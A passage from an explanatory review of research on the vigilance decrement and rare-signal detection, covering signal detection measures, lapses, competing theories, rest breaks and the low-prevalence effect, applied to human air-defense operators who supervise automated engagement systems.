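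An observer with a hit rate of 85 percent and a true false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent might become strict enough to lower the hit rate to 70 percent without losing sensitivity. The false-alarm rate would then fall to about 0.016 percent. With 420 non-signals in each block, the expected number of false alarms would fall from 0.4 to less than 0.1, so most such observers would make none in either block. The common correction of adding half a false alarm to the count in both blocks would then produce an artifact, an apparent fall in d′ from about 4.1 to 3.6.

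Thomson and colleagues designed a task to produce more errors. Over 12 minutes online, participants watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, while for the other group, some were lures, names of animals without four legs, which appeared as often as targets. When the researchers counted every non-target, both groups adopted a stricter criterion for responding and seemed to lose sensitivity. When they compared only targets and lures, where false alarms were frequent enough for a decline to show, the criterion still became stricter but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

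In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) objected that the lures had changed the problem. Objects, lures and targets give three curves instead of two, and an observer may need one cut-off to separate animals from objects and another to separate four-legged animals from the rest. There are also three sensitivities, and an analysis of targets and lures measures only one of them. It omits the observer's ability to tell targets from the objects that made up most of the stream.

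They also pointed out that a near-zero false-alarm rate distorts the criterion as well as d′, because both are calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A shortage of false alarms therefore gives no reason to prefer a stricter criterion over lower sensitivity as the explanation. This is right, but it does little to support the older studies they were defending, because an experiment with hardly any false alarms is poor evidence for either explanation.

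A fall in sensitivity also does not have to change the false-alarm rate. The observer in the table who lost sensitivity kept the false-alarm rate at 2 percent. If that observer had kept c at 0.51 instead, the same fall in hits would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 6 percent, or 26 false alarms in the block. Fraulini and colleagues were correct that sensitivity can decline in either case, so a falling false-alarm rate shows that observers have become less willing to respond but does not rule out other changes.

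Their complaint about online testing has held up less well. Participants could have done the task anywhere and in any company, and nobody had checked it against a laboratory version. The critics then did so themselves in *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (Hancock, Szalma and colleagues, 2019). They gave the task to 130 people in a laboratory and reproduced the original results when they used nonparametric and corrected measures. The online setting apparently did not cause the original results, although the findings still depended on the choice of measure.

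McCarley and colleagues showed in simulations in 2021 that A′ falls when observers become stricter, even if their true sensitivity has not changed. In the table at the start of this section, A′ is 0.96 at the beginning of the watch and about 0.92 in each of the three later rows, including the one where only the criterion has moved. A′ fell by only about 0.02 in two experiments with the ANTI-Vea, a test in which observers watch for a slightly displaced arrow. A stricter criterion could easily produce a change that small.

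Az, an estimate of the area under the ROC curve, fared better in the simulations and stayed fairly stable when false alarms were near zero, partly because it cannot exceed 1. The spurious fall in d′ from 4.1 to 3.6 would lower Az only from 0.998 to 0.994. Researchers who use Az are less likely to report a loss of sensitivity that did not happen, but they would also have trouble detecting a real one in such an easy task.

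### Fitting a curve instead of two rates

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate are two numbers, and no formula can extract sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guesses from them. To get around this, McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people responded at each level. Such a plot, a psychometric curve, usually has an S shape. In the version that Gyles and colleagues describe, the observer attends to some events and lapses on the others, and the probability of a "yes" is

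P(yes) = λg + (1 − λ) Φ((x − k) / σ)

Here x is the strength of the evidence in the event, k is the cut-off and σ is the amount of noise in the observer's processing. The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve into a proportion. The lapse rate is λ, and g is the probability that the observer says "yes" during a lapse. Including g brings back the guessing that Broadbent had rejected, but only when the observer is not attending.

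Each change in the observer alters a different part of the curve. A stricter cut-off shifts it to the right, so the observer needs a stronger signal to respond. Lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top, because an observer who is not attending misses an obvious signal as easily as a faint one. If the observer lapses on 17.6 percent of events and never guesses "yes", the curve levels off at 82.4 percent. Guessing "yes" raises the bottom of the curve.

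McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses by the last block. The loss of sensitivity has been the hardest of these changes to reproduce. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, 2021) reported an online repeat of the experiment, with decisive evidence for lapses and strong evidence for a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" evidence for lower sensitivity, a conventional label for data that barely favor one explanation over another. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, likewise attributed most of the decrement to the criterion and lapses.

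McCarley or Yamani took part in each of these three experiments, so checks by other researchers are especially valuable. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, fitted psychometric curves to existing ANTI-Vea data from 553 people. An earlier analysis of these data with A′ had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity, but the curves gave evidence of lapses instead.

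*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes a larger experiment in which 356 participants judged whether two small marks were unusually far apart. To encourage a loss of sensitivity, the researchers set the marks in moving visual noise and showed a new pair every 1.5 seconds. They found decisive evidence against such a loss. Observers became stricter, lapsed more often and became less likely to guess "yes" when they lapsed. The researchers also reanalyzed an earlier study in which sensitivity had seemed to fall, and attributed the result to a misspecified model. This might happen when a model does not allow for lapses. Its curve must eventually reach 100 percent, so fitting data that level off at 82 percent requires a shallower curve, which looks like lower sensitivity.

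The experiments above used marks, lights and sounds, but a console operator mostly reads symbols and numbers. Gyles and colleagues built a task closer to the operator's. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit readings and decided whether they came from a source with a normal average or one with a different average. One set in five was a signal, meaning it came from the source with the different average. The digits were easy to read, so the difficulty was in estimating the average. Between the first and last four minutes, participants lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often. But their estimates also became less noisy, so they judged the numbers better when they were attending. These changes partly cancelled out, and the effect on detections was modest.

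In an earlier experiment, Warm and colleagues (1984) asked observers to watch for pairs of digits that differed by no more than one, and detections fell over time. When the pairs also had to add up to between 4 and 14, detections rose over time. Other researchers could not reproduce this improvement. Gyles and colleagues doubt that signal detection theory suits such tasks. A person who looks properly at a 3 and a 7 will not think they differ by only one, so errors probably come from slips and guesses, and d′ could fall because these become more frequent.

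Most vigilance tasks count silence as a "no", so a failure to answer looks the same as a decision that no signal appeared. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, a study sponsored by the U.S. Army Research Office. Nine in ten images appeared for 1.64 seconds and the rest for 2.04 seconds. Observers had to call every image short or long, so a failure to answer counted as an omission rather than a "short". Hits and false alarms both fell. The criterion rose by about 0.07 per five-minute block, while d′ fell by an estimated 0.02, a change the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Omissions also became more common, but they did not cause the change in the criterion.

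That result is less favorable to the lapse explanation than the psychometric curves are. But the omissions probably undercount the lapses, because a person whose mind is elsewhere may keep pressing "short" out of habit, since it is right nine times in ten, and the experiment would record a miss. The estimate for d′ is also uncertain enough to allow a fall of up to about 0.06 per block, which would add up over a long watch.

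Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that observers in the usual version of this task respond only to the long images and make few false alarms, so published studies have reported only the fall in detections. Those studies can neither confirm nor contradict the 2026 result.

A stricter criterion is the most consistent finding across these experiments, from Broadbent and Gregory's flashes to the Army-sponsored work. The evidence for lapses is newer but has held up with a different task and a different research group. A loss of sensitivity remains possible in fast or visually difficult tasks, though much of the older evidence for it came from measures that can't reliably distinguish it from the other two changes. The newer experiments are short, and comparisons of four-minute blocks provide little direct evidence about the third hour of a watch, when lapses might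 have become much more frequent.

### What each change would look like at a console

An operator who has lost sensitivity would do worse mainly on difficult cases. An airliner on an odd course would be harder to tell from an attacker, but a track that plainly contradicted its label would still be easy to notice. In semi-automatic mode, this operator would approve more mistaken engagements and refuse more justified ones. Parasuraman's results suggest that the risk is greatest when tracks arrive quickly and the operator has to compare each one with a remembered standard. These conditions are more typical of a raid than of a quiet watch with a few tracks an hour.

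For an operator looking for threats that the system has missed, a stricter criterion means not reporting doubtful tracks. An operator checking the system's labels reports a signal by questioning a label, so a stricter criterion means accepting more labels. When a label is wrong, the operator would then be more likely to approve the mistake in semi-automatic mode or fail to veto it in automatic mode. The operator would also question fewer correct labels, and a supervisor could mistake the drop in queries for good judgment.

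Lapses of attention would affect obvious cases as much as difficult ones. During a lapse, a semi-automatic system waits for the operator's approval, while an automatic one fires. But an operator can also press a button without paying attention, just as laboratory observers guess. Those observers increasingly guess "no signal" as the session goes on, and for someone checking labels, "no signal" means that the label is fine. A lapse in semi-automatic mode could therefore lead to a habitual approval instead of a delay.

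Unmistakable test tracks would reveal lapses without a count of false alarms. The observers in the table who had lost sensitivity or become stricter would detect nearly all of 20 such tracks, while the one who lapsed on 17.6 percent of events would miss about three or four. This assumes that each track is as brief as a laboratory stimulus. A real track usually stays on the screen much longer, so a lapse of a few seconds may only delay the response, while a lapse of several minutes could outlast the time available to act. Gyles and colleagues' model estimates the share of trials on which people lapse but not the length of each lapse, because it draws the observer's state independently every 1.5 seconds.

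## Theories of why detection declines

Theories of the vigilance decrement try to explain why observers adopt a stricter criterion and lapse more often during a watch. The earliest explanations came from research on animal learning and wakefulness. Later ones differ mostly on whether watching for rare signals is too demanding or not demanding enough, and a commander would need to know which before deciding how to counter the decline.

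### Inhibition, arousal and the decision to look

Norman Mackworth explained the decline with ideas from conditioning experiments. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell gradually stops if no food follows. Similarly, he reasoned, observers who are never told whether their reports of double jumps are right will gradually stop making them. This fits his finding that feedback reduced or removed the decline. It also fits the recovery after a break, because conditioned responses that have faded tend to return after a rest. But if unrewarded responses cause the decline, observers should do worse when signals are more frequent, because they respond more often. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people are more accurate under those conditions.

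In 1968 Jane Mackworth proposed that detection declines because observers habituate, meaning that the nervous system responds less to an event as it repeats. Habituation should be strongest when events come quickly, and detection does decline more steeply when they do. Jerison added some physiological support in 1970. Observers detected more signals late in an 80-minute watch when events were further apart, and the brain's electrical response to a repeated sound was also larger when the sounds were further apart. But the brain recordings came from a different experiment, and Jerison's observers were watching a display, not listening.

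Klein and Feltmate point out in *The vigilance decrement* that habituation might also explain the loss of sensitivity that Parasuraman attributed to memory. Listeners in his successive task could have habituated to the tone because they heard it at every event, whereas in the simultaneous task the tone remained unusual.

Jane Mackworth's account also included arousal, a person's general level of wakefulness and readiness. If monotony lowers arousal, stimulants should help, and they do. Amphetamine helped Norman Mackworth's observers, and caffeine reduced the decline in jumping spiders. Physiological measurements give the idea less support. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a 1971 experiment by Frankenhaeuser and colleagues in which people spent three hours either watching for brighter lights or doing a busy task with buttons, levers and pedals. Epinephrine and norepinephrine, two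 stress hormones, rose in both groups. *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement* (2021) found that the pupil's response to individual events tracked declining performance, but its baseline size, a common index of arousal, did not. People do report getting sleepier, and in one 40-minute watch their fatigue ratings rose by 120 percent. An observer can apparently be tense and tired at once, so a single scale of arousal is probably too simple.

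Jerison and Pickett proposed that observers choose to look less often when signals are scarce, because looking takes effort and rarely reveals a signal. Unlike a general fall in arousal, this should reduce detections mainly when observers can miss a signal by glancing away. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when signals stay on the display, as expected if observers look less often but still find a lasting signal eventually. Scerbo and colleagues found that people did worse when events came at irregular intervals and they could no longer rest safely between them. With sounds, the choice would have to concern mental attention, which researchers cannot observe the way they can observe a turned head.

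### Running out of mental resources

In resource theory, an observer has a limited capacity for processing information, and judging one event after another uses it faster than the observer can replenish it. Harder discriminations should therefore produce steeper declines, and rest should reverse them. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) rejected the traditional view that watchkeeping takes little effort and that performance falls because people are understimulated.

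Supporters of the theory disagree about which change in the observer it explains. Fraulini and colleagues define depletion as the cause of a decline in sensitivity, the change that has been hardest to reproduce in recent psychometric-curve experiments. *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused* (Helton and Russell, 2012) uses depletion to explain an increase in lapses. That version fits the newer evidence more easily, but a theory that can explain either change is harder to test with measurements of d′.

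Workload ratings provide more direct support. On the NASA Task Load Index, people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, along with their effort, frustration and performance. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that watchkeeping generally scores higher than mental arithmetic, memory search or grammatical reasoning. The scores rise when signals are harder to see or events come faster, so they reflect more than boredom. Blood flow in the brain also falls as performance declines. Fisk and Schneider trained people for several hundred trials until one task became automatic. Performance on that task then held steady, while performance on tasks that still needed deliberate processing declined.

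The theory has more trouble explaining Adams's experiments, in which observers who monitored many sources showed little or no decline. In 1984, the psychologist David Navon questioned whether resources explained anything at all. If poor performance is the only sign that resources have run out, saying that they have run out merely describes the poor performance. Workload ratings and blood flow avoid this circularity only if they measure depletion and not some other response to a long, unpleasant task.

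### A task designed to make people mindless

Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and colleagues argued in 1997 that repetition leads people to respond mechanically. Their account drew on the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's idea of a supervisory system in the brain that keeps behavior on course and becomes less effective during repetitive work. Their Sustained Attention to Response Task reversed the usual instructions to encourage mindlessness. A person sees a stream of digits and presses a key for every digit except one, such as 3. People who were more absent-minded in daily life made more errors, and so did patients with more severe brain injuries.

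If mindlessness means withdrawing effort, a task that encourages mindlessness should feel easier than ordinary watchkeeping. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested this with 64 students who acted as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds they saw a part, shown as a large dot with a smaller one on each side. One part in 20 was damaged, with one small dot 15 millimeters from the center instead of 10. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts. The other half pressed it for every part except the damaged ones, as in Robertson's task.

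Detections fell in both groups, but less in the group given the modified version, which was meant to cause mindlessness. Time on watch accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in detections in the standard version and about 1 percent in the modified one. Both groups rated their workload almost identically, near the top of the scale and far above the ratings of other students who had sorted cards. They also finished with high distress and low engagement, a measure that combines energy, motivation and concentration. Their worries about their performance rose from 0.20 standard deviations below the norm to 0.56 above it, which is hard to reconcile with thoughtless responding.

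The comparison with card sorting is weaker than it looks because those students worked for only four minutes. Only 16 people in each version rated workload, so a moderate difference between the versions could have gone undetected. In the modified task, an observer who lost focus and stopped pressing would have received credit for detecting any damaged part that appeared. False alarms in that version, which were failures to press for a good part, averaged 15.8 percent, against 3.0 percent in the standard version. Grier and colleagues attributed them to competition between the urge to press and the need to hold back. Some may instead have been lapses of attention, in which case the scoring would have hidden part of the decline in detection.

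The experiment still makes it hard to argue that watchkeepers simply don't try. Helton and Warm (2008), in *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance*, raised another objection. Changing how easy the signals were to see changed how fast detections declined, although the task stayed equally repetitive. People who reported more thoughts unrelated to the task did worse overall, but those reports did not predict who declined more.

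### Wandering thoughts and better uses of attention

Thomson, Besner and Smilek combined parts of both views in their 2015 resource-control account. They proposed that a person's total resources stay about the same during a watch, but that the person gradually loses the ability to keep them on the task, so daydreaming takes a growing share. If so, off-task thoughts should increase as performance falls.

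Robison and colleagues (2022) found some support for a link between off-task thoughts and the decline by comparing younger and older adults. The older group responded slightly more slowly but reported fewer off-task thoughts and showed no vigilance decrement. A simple depletion theory does not easily explain this result, since older people might be expected to have fewer resources. But older volunteers may also be more motivated than students. By contrast, Helton and Warm found no link between off-task thoughts and the decline. Their participants had to recall those thoughts after the task, whereas Robison and colleagues asked during it.

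Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that people withdraw effort because their attention has more valuable uses. In their account, the feeling of effort reflects what a person gives up by continuing. An observer has less and less reason to keep watching a display that shows nothing of interest, while a conversation or a plan for the weekend becomes more attractive. Because the theory doesn't involve a mental resource that runs out, it predicts that making the task more valuable should improve performance immediately, even without rest. Mackworth's telephone message had roughly that effect. High workload ratings are consistent with both this theory and depletion, because Kurzban and colleagues also expect a dull task to feel effortful.

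Several experiments show that goals and rewards matter. Strayer, Robison and Unsworth (2023) gave people a reaction-time task with four possible responses and set some of them a goal that became harder over time. Their response times stayed stable, while those of a comparison group increased. In an earlier experiment, a constant, specific goal reduced very slow responses but not off-task thoughts. Every event in these experiments required a response, so the results are weaker evidence about waiting for a rare signal.

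Trach (2025) cites several experiments in which rewards improved vigilance performance, including work by Esterman and colleagues that offered money or a shorter session. In that work, steady rewards improved overall performance but did not stop it from declining. Resource theorists can interpret the decline as exhaustion, but with steady rewards the amount left to win also shrinks as the session goes on, so people may have had less reason to keep trying near the end.

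Brewer and colleagues (2017) ran four experiments on self-control and found strong evidence that motivation changed but very little that mental control was exhausted. Resource theorists can fairly reply that these were not vigilance tasks. They also distinguish the specific processes people use on watch from a general supply of willpower, which they do not claim to explain.

### Breaks, rests and changes of task

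Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, argued that detection declines because observers stop keeping the task's goal in mind. Lleras had noticed that an unchanging image fades from awareness, and he wondered whether a thought might fade in the same way. If so, briefly setting the task aside and returning to it should help observers keep the goal in mind.

*Give Me a Break* (2011), a University of Illinois article, describes an experiment in which people had to remember some digits while doing a visual vigilance task. The 84 participants, divided into four groups, worked for about an hour. One group left the task twice, briefly, to respond to the digits, and it was the only group whose performance did not fall. Performance declined steeply among observers who held the digits in memory until the end. The result is a problem for the depletion theory, because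 extra work helped people who should have needed less of it. But the groups averaged only 21 people, so the finding needed replication.

Helton and Russell tested brief breaks in 2012, with less encouraging results. In *Rest is best* (2015), they compared a full rest with changes of task. They showed participants small ovals, one every 1.2 seconds, and asked them to respond when an oval was 25 millimeters from the center of the screen instead of 20. After two blocks, participants rested, switched to another task or carried on. The interruption lasted about a minute and three-quarters, and a countdown showed the resting group how much time remained.

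In the first experiment, with 266 students, sensitivity (A′) rose from 0.915 to 0.931 after a rest but fell from 0.908 to 0.883 among those who carried on. It fell almost as much, from 0.910 to 0.886, among those who switched to watching for a letter, so changing the goal did not prevent the decline.

The second experiment had 521 students and two extra groups, who did short memory tests with letters or with the positions of dots. The table compares performance just before and just after the interruption.

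| Activity during the interruption | A′ before | A′ after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rest | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 ms faster |
| Memory for letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a letter | 0.867 | 0.871 | 25 ms slower |
| Memory for positions | 0.863 | 0.853 | 18 ms slower |
| Same task, no interruption | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 ms slower |

Helton and Russell had predicted this pattern from how much each activity overlapped with the main task. They expected rest to help most and continuing the task to help least. Among the other activities, they expected memory for letters to do the least harm because it involves neither locations nor sustained watching. Of the 120 possible orders, 2 were consistent with resource theory, and both A′ and response time matched one of them. They calculated that such a match would occur by chance 1.7 percent of the time.

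That figure overstates how strict the test was. Almost any theory would put rest first and uninterrupted work last, which leaves only six possible orders for the other three activities. Two of those six fit the prediction, so chance would produce a match one time in three. The two matches are not independent evidence, because both measures came from the same people. A′ also falls when observers merely become less willing to report a signal, so the results do not establish that sensitivity changed.

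The second experiment is not strong evidence against Ariga and Lleras's theory. All three groups that changed task had better A′ scores afterward than the group that carried on, although only the resting group improved significantly. The experiment was also a poor match for theirs, because it lasted about seven minutes instead of an hour and nearly one event in five was a signal. Full rest is the better supported remedy, but a brief change of task may still help during a long watch. Schumann and colleagues, reviewing research on rest breaks, say that both the theory and the methods for studying recovery are still inadequate.

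Helton and Russell suggest that some breaks fail because people who do not know when a break will end have to keep watching for the end, which makes the break another vigilance task. An operator who is off the console but listening for an alarm may be in that position.

### More to do or less

If monotony causes the decline, an air defense crew needs more to do during a quiet watch, such as extra checks, conversation or practice tracks. If depletion causes it, these additions could worsen it, and the crew would benefit more from clearer displays, fewer judgments and proper rest. A third approach, based on Kurzban's theory, would be to make the watch itself worth the operator's attention.

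Experiments that add work do not consistently favor either side. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which more demanding judgments removed the decline, but Loeb and colleagues found that this worked only up to a rather low level of demand, beyond which performance fell and the decline returned. The type of work may also matter. In a 2004 experiment by Caggiano and Parasuraman, observers watching for a signal's location showed a decline when they also had to remember positions, but not when they had to remember verbal material. This suggests that a radio conversation might interfere less with watching a radar display than a second map would. However, in Helton and Russell's earlier experiments, both kinds of memory task made the decline steeper when people did them during the watch.

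Grier and colleagues thought that if mindlessness caused the decline, designers could offer little except full automation or harsh punishment for inattention. That seems too pessimistic, since varying the work would be an obvious remedy for a mindless routine. Some of their own suggestions would make sense under several theories: clearer signals, feedback, reliable warnings and more control over when events appear. A clearer signal is easier to judge, and feedback gives the observer a reason to keep going.

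Broadbent had doubted since the 1950s that one explanation was enough, and in 1971 wrote that "no single theory would encompass all of the phenomena of vigilance". Warm, later a leading supporter of resource theory, said in 1977 that the competing models were not mutually exclusive. Klein and Feltmate agree, and expect several causes to act together in proportions that vary with the situation. Their view is the most reasonable reading of the evidence, but it fits almost any result unless someone specifies which cause should dominate and when.

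In 1975 the psychologist Michael Posner suggested that rapid events dull the response to whatever keeps repeating, while slow ones mainly lower general alertness. If he was right, stimulation would help an operator on a quiet watch but would do little to restore the response to each new track in a long raid with many similar ones.

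## Experiments with very rare signals

On a quiet watch, an operator may judge hundreds of tracks without seeing a threat. This rarity alone lowers detection, and it can do so from the first minute, before the operator becomes bored or tired. An operator who expects very few signals will want strong evidence before reporting one.

Jenkins reported in 1958 that observers performed better, and declined less, when signals came more often. The result was ambiguous because adding signals without changing the number of events raises both the number of signals per hour and the signal probability, the share of events that are signals. Colquhoun concluded in 1961 that performance depended on the probability rather than the hourly number.

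Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, varied the probability directly in their task with rows of disks. Separate groups worked for 40 minutes with signals in 2, 6, 18, 24 or 36 percent of the rows. The 2 percent group saw about 24 signals and the 36 percent group about 432. Groups with more signals detected a larger share of them and also made more false reports, while d′ did not depend on the probability. Rare signals therefore made observers more reluctant to report a signal. *The vigilance decrement* wrongly describes a shift toward caution as signals became more common, although its own graph shows the criterion falling. The criterion also rose more during the session when signals were rarer.

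Making signals rarer reduces both detections and false reports. Changes in alertness have a different effect. Jenkins's observers also had to respond to occasional flashes of light, and when they responded quickly to the flashes, they detected more signals on the main display and made fewer false reports.

One recent result is less consistent with these findings. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) showed 56 people a stream of images. The targets, which made up 10, 15 or 20 percent of the images, stayed on the screen slightly longer than the rest. Sensitivity (d′) was higher when targets were more common, but it is hard to estimate in this task, and the three probabilities were close together.

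### Matching reports to signals

In 1978 Craig reanalysed 30 vigilance studies as cases of probability matching, in which people adjust how often they report a signal to match how often signals occur. Observers who begin a watch expecting too many signals report too many. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer, and both their hits and their false alarms fall.

If an observer with a d′ of 2.5 starts by detecting 80 percent of signals and giving false alarms to 5 percent of other events, then in 1,000 events with 20 signals the observer makes about 65 reports, of which 16 are correct. To cut the number of reports to 20 with the same d′, the observer has to raise the criterion, c, from 0.4 to about 1.1. The observer then detects about 11 signals, misses 9 and gives 9 false alarms. Detection falls from 80 to 56 percent, although the observer can see the signals as well as before and never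 stops attending.

Matching would explain why training affects the decline. Gawron reports that newly trained operators decline more than experienced ones, and that training with few signals reduces the difference. Instructors usually pack many signals into a short session, so trainees start a watch expecting more signals than they will get. Gawron also suggests that frequent signals make trainees conservative, but Baddeley and Colquhoun's results suggest the opposite. Trainees who have seen many signals are probably too willing to report them at first, and then have further to adjust.

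Matching cannot be the whole explanation for the decrement. An observer who has learned that signals are rare should still know this after a rest, yet half an hour away from Mackworth's clock fully restored performance. Matching also does not explain lapses, which the psychometric-curve experiments found repeatedly.

### Rare targets in pictures that stay on the screen

The signals in most vigilance experiments last only a moment. People also miss more targets when targets are rare in pictures that stay in view until they answer, which researchers call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked participants to look for a tool in cluttered displays. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

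In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) reproduced the effect with 20 young adults and then largely removed it. Half of their observers could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The experimenters told everyone how common tools would be, but never whether an answer was right.

| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
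|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

Without corrections, these averages give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. The d′ values agree closely, but they rest on only about 17 false alarms in total. Fleck and Mitroff thought that many of the misses were slips of action, in which observers pressed "absent" too fast after a long run of empty displays and noticed the tool as they did so.

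That may explain much of the effect in quick tasks, where their observers took less than three seconds per display. Other experiments suggest that haste is only part of the cause. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review several attempts to remove the effect. In one, making people wait before answering did not eliminate it. In another, Taylor and colleagues asked which item most resembled the target instead of whether a target was there, and the effect disappeared. It returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had chosen was really a target. This suggests that rarity affects the decision to say "yes" even when the observer has already picked out the right object.

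The task in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022) is more like a watch because the search is continuous rather than divided into separate pictures. Participants looked for two kinds of target at once, one rarer than the other. They missed the rarer kind more often and took longer to find it. General drowsiness would not explain this difference, since it would have affected both kinds.

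Time on task may account for part of the effect of signal rarity in some experiments. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a simulated baggage search in which observers missed about 20 percent of guns and knives when there were 20 threats in 40 bags, and about 40 percent when there were 20 in 1,000. The second condition also had 25 times as many bags to search. Baddeley and Colquhoun avoided this problem by testing every group for 40 minutes.

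The largest synthesis so far, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and supports a stricter criterion. When targets were rare, the criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations higher, while the difference in sensitivity was 0.13 and could have been zero. The size of the criterion shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results, and data were available for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

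Caruso and colleagues also found that telling people after every picture whether they were right made the shift larger. When targets are rare in a picture search, most feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Feedback helped Mackworth's observers at the clock, but they responded only to signals, so their feedback presumably concerned hits, misses and false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff found the effect without giving feedback, so feedback cannot be essential to it, but they had announced the odds in advance. The effect seems to depend mostly on what people believe about the odds.

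Professionals can also miss more signals when signals are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 cases, half with cancer, one or two a week into the normal workload of expert mammographers in a working clinic. According to WBUR (2011), the radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers, but 12 percent when they read the same 100 cases in one sitting. Wolfe cautioned against treating the 30 percent as the hospital's usual error rate. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy, so the effect does not appear in every setting.

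### The best place for the cut-off

A stricter criterion for rare signals can be the right response to the odds. Suppose an event produces evidence that is β times as common among signals as among non-signals. If p is the signal probability, the odds that this event is a signal are β × p/(1 − p). Reporting a real signal gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. Reporting a non-signal gives up the value of a correct rejection and incurs the cost of a false alarm. The observer should report whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, so the best cut-off is the point where they are equal:

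β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)/(value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

Because ln β = d′ × c, the best c is ln β* divided by d′. For an observer with a d′ of 3 and one signal in 1,000 events, the first bracket is 999. If the stakes are equal, the second bracket is 1, and the best c is 6.91/3, or about 2.30. The table shows how the best c changes with the stakes, which are invented for illustration. Each comparison of stakes covers the whole difference between a right and a wrong answer.

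| Stakes | Best c | Hits | False-alarm rate | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm is 10 times as costly as a miss | 3.07 | 6% | 0.0002% | 96% |
| Equal | 2.30 | 21% | 0.007% | 75% |
| A miss is 100 times as costly as a false alarm | 0.77 | 77% | 1.2% | 6% |
| A miss is 999 times as costly as a false alarm | 0 | 93% | 6.7% | 1.4% |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a perfectly rational and attentive observer misses nearly four signals in five. To detect 93 percent of signals, the observer would have to respond to such weak evidence that about 71 of every 72 reports would be false.

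People do not follow the formula exactly. With the d′ of Fleck and Mitroff's observers and equal stakes, the best criterion (c) would have been 0 when half the displays contained a tool and about 1.0 when 2 percent did. The observers' actual c was higher in both conditions, even though the experimenters had stressed the importance of finding every tool. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two favored different targets. Telling a crew that a miss would be catastrophic may therefore shift their criterion less than the stakes warrant.

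An observer can also misjudge how common signals are. Gawron describes a "vicious circle" in which people base this estimate on how often they themselves report a signal. The equal-stakes observer in the table makes only about 0.28 reports per 1,000 events, because most signals go unreported. If the observer takes that figure as the new estimate of p, the best c rises to about 2.7 and hits fall from 21 to 11 percent, which makes the next estimate lower still.

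### A missile missed or an airliner shot down

In air defense, a miss can let a missile hit a city or a base, and a false alarm can lead a crew to shoot down a friendly or civilian aircraft. Neither end of the table is acceptable, because a lenient crew would endanger too many aircraft and a strict one would let too many threats through. No criterion makes both errors rare when d′ is 3 and threats are this scarce.

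Better evidence can reduce both misses and the share of reports that are false. A second, independent source that is equally informative would raise d′ from 3 to about 4.2. If a miss and a false alarm are equally serious, hits would then rise from 21 to 69 percent, and the share of reports that are real from 75 to 89 percent. A call to another unit might supply such evidence, but only if that unit does not rely on the same radar track or the same mistaken label.

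A crew can also use two cut-offs, a lenient one for questioning a track and a strict one for firing at it. Many false alarms are tolerable if each leads only to a radio call. However, a fast missile may not leave time for questioning, and too many calls could swamp the people who answer them. Fleck and Mitroff's correction key suggests that the two errors also differ in how easily they can be corrected. An operator who has passed over a threat can change the decision while the track is still on the screen, but usually has far less chance to undo a launch.

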